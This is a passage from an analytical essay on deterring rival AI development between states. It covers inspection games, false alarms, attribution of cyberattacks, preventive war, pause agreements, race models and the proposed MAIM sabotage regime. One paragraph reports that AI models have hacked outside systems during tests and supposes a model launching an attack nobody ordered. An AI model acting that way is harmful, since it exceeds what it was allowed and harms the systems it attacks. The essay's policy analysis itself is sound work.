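As detection gets worse, violations rise gradually to about 31% and then jump to 100%. Below 40% detection, violating pays even if the inspector looks every single time. (Below 12.5%, inspections catch so little that they aren't worth their cost, and the inspector gives up.)

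The second kind of instability exists even with a perfect detector. A transport company can tolerate a violation rate of 12.5%, but with perfect detection the rival still has a 54% chance of getting away with at least one violation in ten rounds. If a single violation would be catastrophic, this equilibrium is useless even though it is stable.

If a caught rival gets −16 instead of −6, the inspector needs to look only 20% of the time, but the rival still violates 12.5% of the time, because the violation rate depends on the inspector's payoffs. Kirstein, an economist who treats doping in sport as an inspection game, similarly concludes that nobody can deter doping completely and that heavier punishment doesn't make athletes more likely to comply. However, harsher threats can partly make up for weak monitoring, because the −16 penalty lowers the detection rate at which deterrence collapses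 from 40% to 20%. With a detection rate of 25%, it would cut violations from every round to half of them.

If the inspector would lose 1,000 instead of 10 from a missed violation, it has so much more reason to inspect that the rival violates only about 0.1% of the time, assuming perfect detection. This is a point against step 5, because governments would presumably watch hardest for the most dangerous violations. But a capability that frightens the inspector will often also tempt the rival. If an undetected violation is worth 100 to the rival instead of 4, and the punishment stays the same, the chance of being caught has to reach about 94% before complying makes sense.

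### Announcing the odds

The equilibrium above assumes that the inspector decides afresh in each round. The mathematician Michael Maschler studied what happens if the inspector can commit to a plan in advance, which von Stengel (2014) calls inspector leadership. If detection is certain and the inspector announces a slightly more than 40% chance of inspection in every round, the rival does best by always complying. The inspector then loses about 0.4 per round on inspections, compared with an average loss of 1.25 in the original equilibrium. With a 50% chance of detection, the announced chance of inspection has to be slightly above 80%, and the inspector's loss falls from 2.5 to about 0.8.

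Announcing an inspection policy works only if the inspector can't abandon it later, because each inspection looks pointless once the rival complies. A treaty can bind the inspector by fixing in advance a schedule of random checks, such as re-running a random 0.1% of a data centre's work. A government that relies on spies and hunches isn't bound to a schedule, so a treaty can improve deterrence even if the monitoring equipment is no better.

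Commitment doesn't help a monitor with less than 40% detection, since the inspector can't look more than 100% of the time. A fixed quota of visits causes another problem, which Melvin Dresher analysed in a game that von Stengel generalises. The inspector has to spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. Suppose it has one inspection for two months, and its rival gains as much from an undetected violation as it loses from a detected one. If the inspector comes in the first month, the rival can safely violate in the second, but if the inspector always waits, the rival can safely violate in the first. The inspector's best strategy is to come in the first month one time in three. If the inspector commits to its strategy in advance, the rival complies for as long as inspections remain. Once they run out, it can violate without being caught, which is a weakness of annual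 quotas like the ones Khrushchev and the Americans negotiated over.

### What an alarm is worth

The game so far has no false alarms. Suppose the rival violates the treaty in 10% of rounds, and a monitor flags 60% of violations but also 20% of honest rounds. In 1,000 rounds, the monitor will flag about 60 of the 100 violations and 180 of the 900 honest rounds. Only 60 of the 240 alarms, or 25%, will be real.

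A government that carried out its threat after every such alarm would punish an innocent rival three times out of four. A threat to do so is credible only if ignoring a real violation is more than three times as bad as punishing an innocent party. If the government instead acts only when a violation is more likely than not, the rival can violate up to a quarter of the time before an alarm would justify punishment.

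Suppose the government punishes the rival after every alarm anyway, and that punishment costs the rival 10 whether or not it is guilty (the difference between 4 and −6 in the inspection game). A violator then expects 4 − 6 = −2. An honest rival also expects −2, so the threat gives it no reason to comply. With these payoffs, the threat deters only if the alarm rate is more than 40 percentage points higher for violators than for honest rivals. The political scientist Erica Lonergan likewise argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) that an effective threat has to include reassurance that a state which complies won't suffer anyway.

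Engineers would improve the monitor much more by reducing false alarms than by detecting more violations. Cutting false alarms from 20% to 2% would increase the chance that an alarm is real from 25% to 77%, while raising detection from 60% to 100% would increase it to only 36%. Repeating the test also helps if the errors are independent. A second alarm makes a violation 50% likely and a third makes it 75% likely, though a real violation would set off three alarms in a row only about a fifth of the time.

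Successful deterrence makes the problem worse because a larger share of alarms are false when violations are rare. If the rival violated only 1% of the time, an alarm from the original monitor would have a 3% chance of being real. A government that had seen dozens of false alarms would probably stop reacting to alarms, and the rival might notice that it had stopped.

The best solution is to threaten a milder response. A 25% chance of a violation is too low to justify sanctions but high enough to justify demanding an explanation or sending inspectors. The threat to investigate is credible because investigating an innocent rival does little harm, at least if the inspectors don't learn too many secrets. Severe punishment can then wait for stronger evidence. This approach requires the rival to let inspectors in or face consequences for refusing, so it works much better inside a treaty than outside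 one.

### Who did it?

So far there has been only one suspect. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a defender who faces several possible attackers and can make three kinds of mistake. The defender may see an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong party. All three have happened in cyber conflict:

- In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database. The hackers turned out to be working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate a Russian attack.
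- The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs.
- In 1998 the United States traced an intrusion into military computers to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq and sent a strike team. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, at most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike in any round. The defender then receives an imperfect signal and decides whom to punish, if anyone. The defender wants to punish the guilty and is worse off if it punishes the innocent. Each attacker weighs the benefit of attacking against the extra risk of retaliation.

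When a defender can't be sure who attacked, the attackers' choices affect one another, even though none of them cares what the others do. If North Korea attacks more often, the defender becomes quicker to blame North Korea for any given attack and slower to blame Russia, so Russia can attack more safely. Likewise, if a country always suspects the same two rivals, everyone else can attack it with little risk of being blamed. According to American officials, Russian military hackers exploited this kind of suspicion during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, when they used North Korean internet addresses to disguise their attack. Wolitzky told MIT News that "imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral."

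The model always has exactly one equilibrium, so attribution problems don't make deterrence unstable in the first sense, but they do increase the number of attacks. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Better information in general usually does too, but Baliga and colleagues found two exceptions.

Better detection of attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken deterrence. In one example, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. It fails to detect a third of each country's attacks, but any attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure enough that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi, so it stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack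 more. Attacks that look Israeli are then more likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel too. In the new equilibrium, both countries attack at every opportunity and Iran never retaliates.

The other exception can occur with only one attacker. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use and that it can find in some of their attacks. Finding the code makes the United States certain that North Korea attacked, but when the code is absent, a suspicious signal is less convincing than it was before the discovery, so the United States retaliates less often. With the numbers in the example, North Korea's attack rate rises from 25% to 33%.

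A government can avoid some of this by committing itself in advance, as in the inspection game. The best policy is to retaliate more only after some attacks, and it may require retaliating less after the most ambiguous ones. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) add in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* that a defender that can't reliably attribute attacks can sometimes still deter them by signalling its ability to retaliate, even if the signals are noisy.

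An AI model could also carry out an attack that no one ordered. Models have already hacked outside systems during tests, so after a real attack a government could blame a malfunctioning model, whether or not that was true. The victim would have to decide whether to punish a state for losing control of its software as harshly as for ordering an attack. If the punishment were lighter, states could order attacks and blame their own models, much as Russia tried to shift blame to North Korea.

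### Using AI and building it

Attribution models start with an attack, but a government may want to act much earlier. Deterring someone from using AI dangerously is a different task from deterring them from building it.

Dangerous use usually has a victim. If someone crashes a power grid, the victim knows that something is wrong and can look for evidence of the cause. That evidence may be poor, as it was with Stuxnet. Biological attacks could be even harder to recognise, since an outbreak can look natural. Genetic sequencing suggests that the virus behind the influenza epidemic of 1977–1978 came from a research laboratory, though this wasn't obvious to the people infected. Still, an attack gives investigators evidence to examine, and they may be able to infer from it how capable the attacker is.

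Secret AI development would be hard to deter because training a model harms nobody directly and may leave only indirect signs, such as missing chips or a data centre that uses more power than it should. Lonergan gives other reasons. A government can't threaten clearly if it doesn't know what the forbidden capability would look like or which signs would show that a rival was close to it. Progress may be gradual, without an obvious line to cross. And if everyone expects an enormous advantage from the technology, no punishment may be large enough to outweigh it.

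Lonergan is more hopeful that threats can deter particular uses of military AI in particular situations. Lonergan compares this to cyberspace, where great powers have failed to deter hacking in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks. A government could also threaten what AI development depends on, including data centres, chips and energy supplies. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposed sabotage regime, relies on that possibility.

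Threats against using an AI system might come too late if the system would be decisive as soon as it worked, because a government cannot count on punishing a rival that has just gained the ability to disarm it. This pushes governments back towards the harder task of deterring the system's development. For AI-assisted hacking or disinformation, waiting for the harm and then responding is a realistic policy, even if attribution is poor.

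### Striking before it is too late

A government that thinks a rival is secretly building something decisive may be tempted to attack first. Theorists of war used to regard a large, rapid shift in power as a sufficient cause of preventive war, because the rising state can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that this explanation is incomplete when the shift comes from a decision to arm. If others can see the decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. But if the rival can hide the decision, it may hope to finish the weapon before others find out, and because they know this, they may strike without conclusive evidence.

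Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of Iran, which has long said that its nuclear programme is peaceful. Iran would say the same if it wanted a bomb. The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits the theory even better, because other governments couldn't be sure that Iraq had stopped its weapons programmes.

A monitor that raises false alarms could lead a state to start a war. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival completed a decisive AI system, but only 20 if it launched a preventive strike, which would always succeed. The state should strike if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival is building one. Before any monitoring, the chance is 10%, so it holds back. If it then uses the monitor that flags 60% of violations and 20% of honest rounds, an alarm raises the chance to 25%, which is too low to justify sanctions but high enough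 to justify a strike. The state therefore attacks in 24% of rounds, and three-quarters of those attacks are mistakes.

With a cheaper strike, the same monitor prevents wars. If attacking costs only 8, a 10% suspicion is already enough, so without a monitor the state would attack at once. With the monitor, it attacks only after an alarm, because the chance of a violation falls to about 5% when there isn't one. Weak monitoring can therefore create the third kind of instability or reduce it, depending on how frightened the governments were to begin with. (These sums hold the rival's behaviour fixed. In a full model, the rival would respond to the risk of attack.)

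Even if rivals can see all of each other's investments, this prevents war only if a new capability takes long enough to arrive that they can act first. The large data centres needed for frontier training give some warning, but a better algorithm running on existing chips might give almost none.

A state can also reduce a rival's fear without better detection by signalling its intentions, which counting chips can't reveal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI and wants to convince a rival that it won't abuse it. The rival must decide whether to attack before the state gains that advantage. The paper examines four kinds of costly signal, including making commitments that would harm the state if it later abused its power, and making a large sacrifice up front.

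*Hedging for Better Bets*, an article on rising and declining powers, is more optimistic than the older theory. If a rising state could escape all opposition by acting friendly, even a hostile one would do so, and its behaviour would reveal nothing about its aims. Mild containment, short of war, makes pretending less rewarding, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. That evidence can dissuade the declining state from attacking even when it expects to lose a lot of power. Export controls on AI chips might serve as this kind of containment, but a power shift that takes months would leave little time to learn from anyone's behaviour.

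### An agreement with a clock

The fourth kind of instability develops slowly. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI while one of them is six months ahead. Either could secretly restart development, but if the other finds out in time, it restarts too, so the threat is to resume the race.

In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully, and 1.0 in an open race. If *d* is the chance that the other country finds out in time, a secret breakout has an expected payoff of 3.2(1 − *d*) + 1.0*d*. This falls to 2.5 at *d* ≈ 32%, and beyond that point cheating is worse than keeping the pause. Deterrence therefore doesn't require near-certain detection, which is probably the strongest reply to step 5.

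But the same figure means that if a country tries to break out anyway, it succeeds 68% of the time. A leader who miscalculates, or who wants supremacy more than the payoffs assume, would probably succeed. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which in the example costs far more than either country gains from the pause. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, a breakout at the start has about a 51% chance of success.

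The pause becomes harder to enforce over time, even though it freezes both countries' AI, because they keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the model. A secret project that starts later has more chips, so it catches up faster. If the country behind starts one at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The other country then has less time to detect the project, so it has to monitor more intensively. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

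The agreement can last 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but it can't start if monitoring costs twice as much. Closely matched rivals are harder to deter. A country that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is discouraging if China's best laboratories are only months behind America's and catch up on chips.

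Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its speed. Because growth in computing power drives the agreement's breakdown, a treaty that also limited new chips would delay it. Gan finds that a shared commitment to safety research also helps, by making the pause more valuable to both countries. In the example, it extends the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

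Two of the model's assumptions favor deterrence. It assumes that every detected violation is real, so nobody restarts the race because of a false alarm, and it doesn't count the secrets that inspectors might learn as a drawback of monitoring. It also assumes that a country would restart the race if it caught its rival cheating, which may not hold if racing is too dangerous. Gan also tests much higher risks, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leading country would then rather stay paused and let its rival advance. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement is viable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

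Monitoring makes it possible to sustain a pause, but somebody still has to persuade both governments to begin one. There is still a bad equilibrium, much as in the trust dilemma, in which both countries race because each expects the other to.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares the stability of different kinds of agreement by how much defecting first would raise a party's chance of winning the race. If inspectors detect a violation quickly, the defector can't build much of a lead, so members of a treaty that relies on verification have less reason to defect, even though they keep the means to restart suddenly. In Gan's terms, a short delay before detection matters more than a high chance of detecting the violation eventually.

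### When knowing more makes a race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason for caution before concluding from all these models that states should learn as much about each other as they can. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there's a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

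Suppose two teams each regard the other's victory as no better than a disaster, and each team's capability can be anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose full safety, and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is well ahead can be careful, but a team with a close rival takes fewer safety precautions.

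The ranking can change with the model's assumptions. If the teams are half as hostile and their capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams know both capabilities. In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but governments can't realistically arrange that.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. Luck also matters in their model, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two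 above a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. Below that level, cutting corners on safety improves a state's chances too little to be worthwhile, even for close rivals, and states that discover a large gap have less reason to do it.

Their historical examples support both halves of the result, though not equally well. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Americans that they had a close rival, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. They use the missile gap to show the danger of private information. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly. By 1961 Americans had learned that they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Yet they had built more than 1,000 by 1965, so learning the truth doesn't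 seem to have slowed the buildup much. Albert Einstein's support for the atomic bomb is a better example of harmful ignorance. He later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

These race models are about how capable a rival is. An inspection game is about whether a rival has broken a rule, and the model of Baliga and colleagues adds the question of who did it. Debs and Monteiro consider whether a rival has secretly begun to arm. A state could in principle learn that no one has exceeded a training limit without learning how good anyone's models are. So the finding that knowledge of capabilities makes races more dangerous is not an argument against verifying compliance.

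In practice, chip counts and training records often reveal both kinds of information. This may do no harm while an agreement holds, because nobody is racing. But if the agreement collapses, both countries keep what they have learned, and hostile rivals who know they are about equally advanced are in the worst position in either model. The filterable monitors that Daley proposes would therefore be useful for hiding how close the rivals are, as well as for protecting secrets.

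## Could threats of sabotage keep the peace without agreed verification?

Without waiting for a treaty, a government could use its own spies to watch its rivals' AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that alarmed it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed this kind of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a data company. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have destroyed both. If MAIM worked, step 5 of the argument would be wrong, because deterrence could be stable while verification lagged.

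### How the threat is meant to work

A state with sole control of a superintelligence might soon have weapons that nobody could resist, and perhaps a way around its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals wouldn't believe a promise not to use these capabilities. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI. So they would rather sabotage the project than let it finish, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

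The proposed responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives two reasons for escalating slowly. The target gets a chance to back down, and the attacker may find that a mild attack is enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to make the stand-off more stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they found intolerable. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them so heavily that a rival thought they were seeking dominance. They would try to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer chatbots. Eventually, inspections carried out partly by AI would supplement the spying.

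MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and its rivals believe the threat because some of its weapons would survive. Under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival has harmed anyone. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, Mazarr objects that this inverts MAD. The Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would use first strikes to enforce its rules. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including an unmistakable red line, visible warning of an attack and certainty about who launched it. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three.

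Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM doesn't need forces that can survive an attack, because it doesn't rely on retaliation. It doesn't need attribution either, because a developer who expects a project to fail may give it up regardless of who would cause the failure. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

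They are right about surviving forces, but only half right about attribution. They also argue that if other communication fails, a rival can learn from early attacks that it has crossed a line. That works only if the rival knows it has been attacked, and by whom. The Iranians could learn nothing about anyone's red lines from Stuxnet while they still thought the damage was an accident or their own people's fault. Covert sabotage can slow a project down, but it can't serve as a warning unless the attacker admits responsibility, which may bring retaliation.

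For the threat of sabotage to work, rivals must be able to see the project, know when it has crossed the line, and stop it in time, and they must be willing to take the risk. MIRI divides these conditions more finely in a list of seven, and adds that the threatened loss must outweigh what the target stands to gain and that the target must care about weighing the two.

### Seeing the project and knowing the line

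In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can see enough of their rivals' AI progress. He argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to it, because a new algorithm or a better way of learning from data may matter just as much. Officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model after using far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Governments might also overestimate a rival. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might conclude that it was racing for superintelligence. Arnold adds that governments would have to watch many laboratories, that a state might spread false information to look less advanced than it was, and that spying to monitor a rival is hard to tell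 from spying to steal its technology.

After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on special paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington wouldn't accept the news until they saw more evidence. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters for detecting the first superintelligence. MAIM needs earlier detection than the filters provided, because they detected a bomb that had already exploded, and a saboteur has to find the project some time before it succeeds.

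Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI is unusually exposed, because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too big and hot to hide easily underground, and because security at most laboratories is lax. They also say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but it doesn't show that threats can work despite poor visibility.

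Their example of a line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. They argue that sabotage would clearly be justified if thousands of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI. But a developer can reach that point gradually, through steps that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI calls this salami slicing, as do Wildeford and Delaney.

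Such a line is hard to locate even from inside a company. METR had confidential data and still couldn't say for certain whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. A foreign intelligence service would have much less evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that Russia is more careful because it doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down.

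These are good examples of vague threats that work, but in all of them other people can see what happened. A blackout is obvious, and a jet shows up on radar. A court deciding whether someone behaved reasonably hears both sides and can order them to produce documents. Under MAIM, a frightened government would have to decide alone about something it could barely see.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these far more easily, but some of the benefits of advanced AI would come later. States would also have to threaten to attack what most governments now regard as ordinary industry. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier lines if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence, and say that transparency measures would help states commit to those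 lines.

### Five months to respond

Even a government that knows where its line is needs time to respond. Suppose that it takes three months to notice that a rival has crossed the line, one month to decide what to do and one month to do it. The threat then fails against any project that can get from the line to a decisive system in less than five months. If agreed inspections cut the time to notice from three months to one, the total would fall to three:

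| Time from the line to a decisive system | Spies notice after three months | Inspectors notice after one month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7 months to spare | 9 months to spare |
| 6 months | 1 month to spare | 3 months to spare |
| 4 months | 1 month too late | 1 month to spare |
| 2 months | 3 months too late | 1 month too late |

The average time to notice a project can be misleading. If noticing takes one to five months, with every length equally likely, the average is still three. But a project that needs six months will succeed whenever noticing takes more than four, which will happen a quarter of the time.

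Critics and defenders of MAIM disagree about the figures in the first column. David Abecassis, a critic, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, which they consider plenty of time. But the lower end of that range is too short if the response takes five months.

They wrote that in September 2025. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests that AI research has sped up since then. If AI tripled the pace of research, a 12-month project would take four months, and a government relying on spies would be a month too late.

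Partial automation makes this worse, because developers can do more of the work before they cross the line. If a developer completes two-thirds of a 12-month project while human researchers are still directing the work, only four months' work remains after the line. At triple speed, that takes about 40 days, which is too little time even for the inspectors in the table.

Governments can use AI to speed up their own work too, for example by having it search intercepted messages. Research also still depends on experiments that need a lot of chips, which governments can look for. But AI is less likely to shorten the month that politicians spend deciding whether to risk a war. A government could save that month by authorising an attack in advance, but then nobody would check whether the alarm was false before the attack began.

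A slow transition causes a different problem for MAIM. Delaney points out that if progress is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead, since China could copy its advances or steal its models, and China would then have no need to attack. If progress is too fast, China may not notice an American project in time to stop it. So the threat is useful only between those extremes, and faster research makes it more likely that a project will move too fast.

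*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes a disagreement about whether speed is dangerous in itself. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody is sure what rivals have, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage replies, in effect, that haste makes developers cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's solution fits badly with MAIM, because a shorter period of uncertainty would also leave governments less time to respond.

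### Stopping the project

Even if a government acts in time, its sabotage still has to do enough damage. MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI projects rather than end them, because developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model and other data centres can keep working. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, which slowed both countries' progress but did not stop it. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

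Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. They say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and that defending against every kind of sabotage would take enough time and effort to hold a developer back. Delaney mentions the subtler possibility that a country might stop trusting its own models if it thought a rival had tampered with them.

How much a delay achieves depends on its length. Suppose a project needs 12 months of work and a rival attacks it every five months. If each attack destroys three months' progress, the project finishes after 24 months instead of 12, but if each destroys five, it never finishes. An extra year would be valuable if the two governments used it to negotiate or to make AI safer. But if each sabotaged the other equally, they could end up in the same race at a slower pace, with more hostility between them.

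The threatened loss also has to outweigh the prize. Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers objected that a country whose project is sabotaged ends up with much the same loss as one that gives up voluntarily, so it might as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, and an attempt to build it costs 1. The attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage succeeds at least 99% of the time. If the government also lost 50 as punishment for a failed attempt, sabotage would need to succeed only about two-thirds of the time to deter the attempt. MIRI similarly thinks the threat to a project alone would probably be too weak, so MAIM would have to rely on the threat of wider attacks, which is also the threat most likely to start a war.

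Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Threatening sabotage over the riskiest methods could steer the rival towards safer ones, and the cost of protecting its project would slow the rival down. If it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, other states would at least know its intentions, and "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't say what those steps would be. Their argument is a reasonable case for using threats to slow a rival and learn its intentions, but a weaker case for expecting threats to keep the peace.

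### Would anyone dare?

The United States announced in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney use this to argue that threats of retaliation could deter sabotage. China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that nuclear and conventional forces do much to discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure, but that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where the threshold for such a response lies. Attacks that are easy to deny may also do less damage. So the attacks a government would be most willing to make are probably the least able to stop a superintelligence project.

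The ladder is supposed to solve this by letting a government show its resolve gradually. Climbing it one rung at a time is the safest way to carry out the threat, but also the slowest. There are four rungs above espionage. If a government spent a month on each to see whether the rival would back down, acting would take four months instead of one, and the whole response would take eight months instead of five. Mazarr adds that if a country completed its superintelligence before the attack came, it could prevent the attack.

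James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, questions whether the stakes are as high as MAIM assumes. Fearon argues that even very advanced AI wouldn't let an attacker conquer a country with well-organised nuclear forces, because the attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions and the defender could use decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. If so, losing the race would be bad but survivable, and states would have less reason to take extreme measures. Fearon worries more that AI would help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, a danger that states might cooperate to contain.

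Fearon may be right about the weapons, but Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if states believe advanced AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, they have an incentive to go to war to stop a rival from getting it. The paper still lists carefully designed deterrence as "perhaps" one of the alternatives to racing.

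MAIM depends on the same belief. China won't threaten an American project unless it thinks the result would be decisive, and the United States won't take the threat seriously unless it knows that China thinks so. Delaney therefore suggests making China more concerned about the risks of racing, as one of several policies for someone who prefers MAIM to an American race. Mueller advises almost the reverse, that the leading country should avoid overselling what AI could do for its armed forces. If Fearon is right, Mueller's advice is much safer, because convincing generals of a danger that doesn't exist could cause a war.

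Delaney estimates the probability of each step that MAIM depends on. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The inputs are one researcher's judgement, and Delaney acknowledges that they aren't entirely independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. But they illustrate how MAIM could fail at several points even if each step seems more likely than not.

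### Spies instead of inspectors

MAIM can begin without agreed verification, but it still needs the information that verification would provide. A government has to find a rival's project and judge how close it is to the threshold for sabotage, early enough to respond. Without inspectors, it has to rely on spies, who have less access than inspectors would and whom the rival is trying to mislead.

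The defenders of MAIM largely accept this. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM don't need treaties but that more stable forms include verification. They argue that deterrence is a way to reach those forms, because states won't hurry to build verification tools without a strong reason and the threat of sabotage would provide one. Delaney thinks that whether the regime could last for years or decades "depends crucially on verification", because without it each side would be tempted to break out before the other did.

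MIRI finds it circular to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. This objection is only partly right, because satellites and spies can find many large data centres. A government could demand access to one it knew about and treat a refusal as grounds for escalation. This wouldn't work for a hidden project, and an innocent country might also refuse in order to protect its secrets, as Iraq did.

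When rivals rely on spying, an innocent country also has no good way to clear itself. In Arnold's example, China could resolve a false alarm under a treaty by showing inspectors that its new chips were for a cloud service. Under MAIM, the same openness would show a potential attacker what to hit. This is the transparency-security trade-off again, and announcing the attacks in advance makes it worse by giving states even more reason to hide, although MAIM depends on their staying visible and vulnerable.

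The most likely result may be an equilibrium in which the countries keep sabotaging each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but when the game is played once, the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding decisive weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes more plausible when the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control. MIRI's exercises ended similarly, with constant sabotage and continued progress. That outcome is stable in the sense that neither country gains by stopping alone, but it doesn't deter dangerous development.

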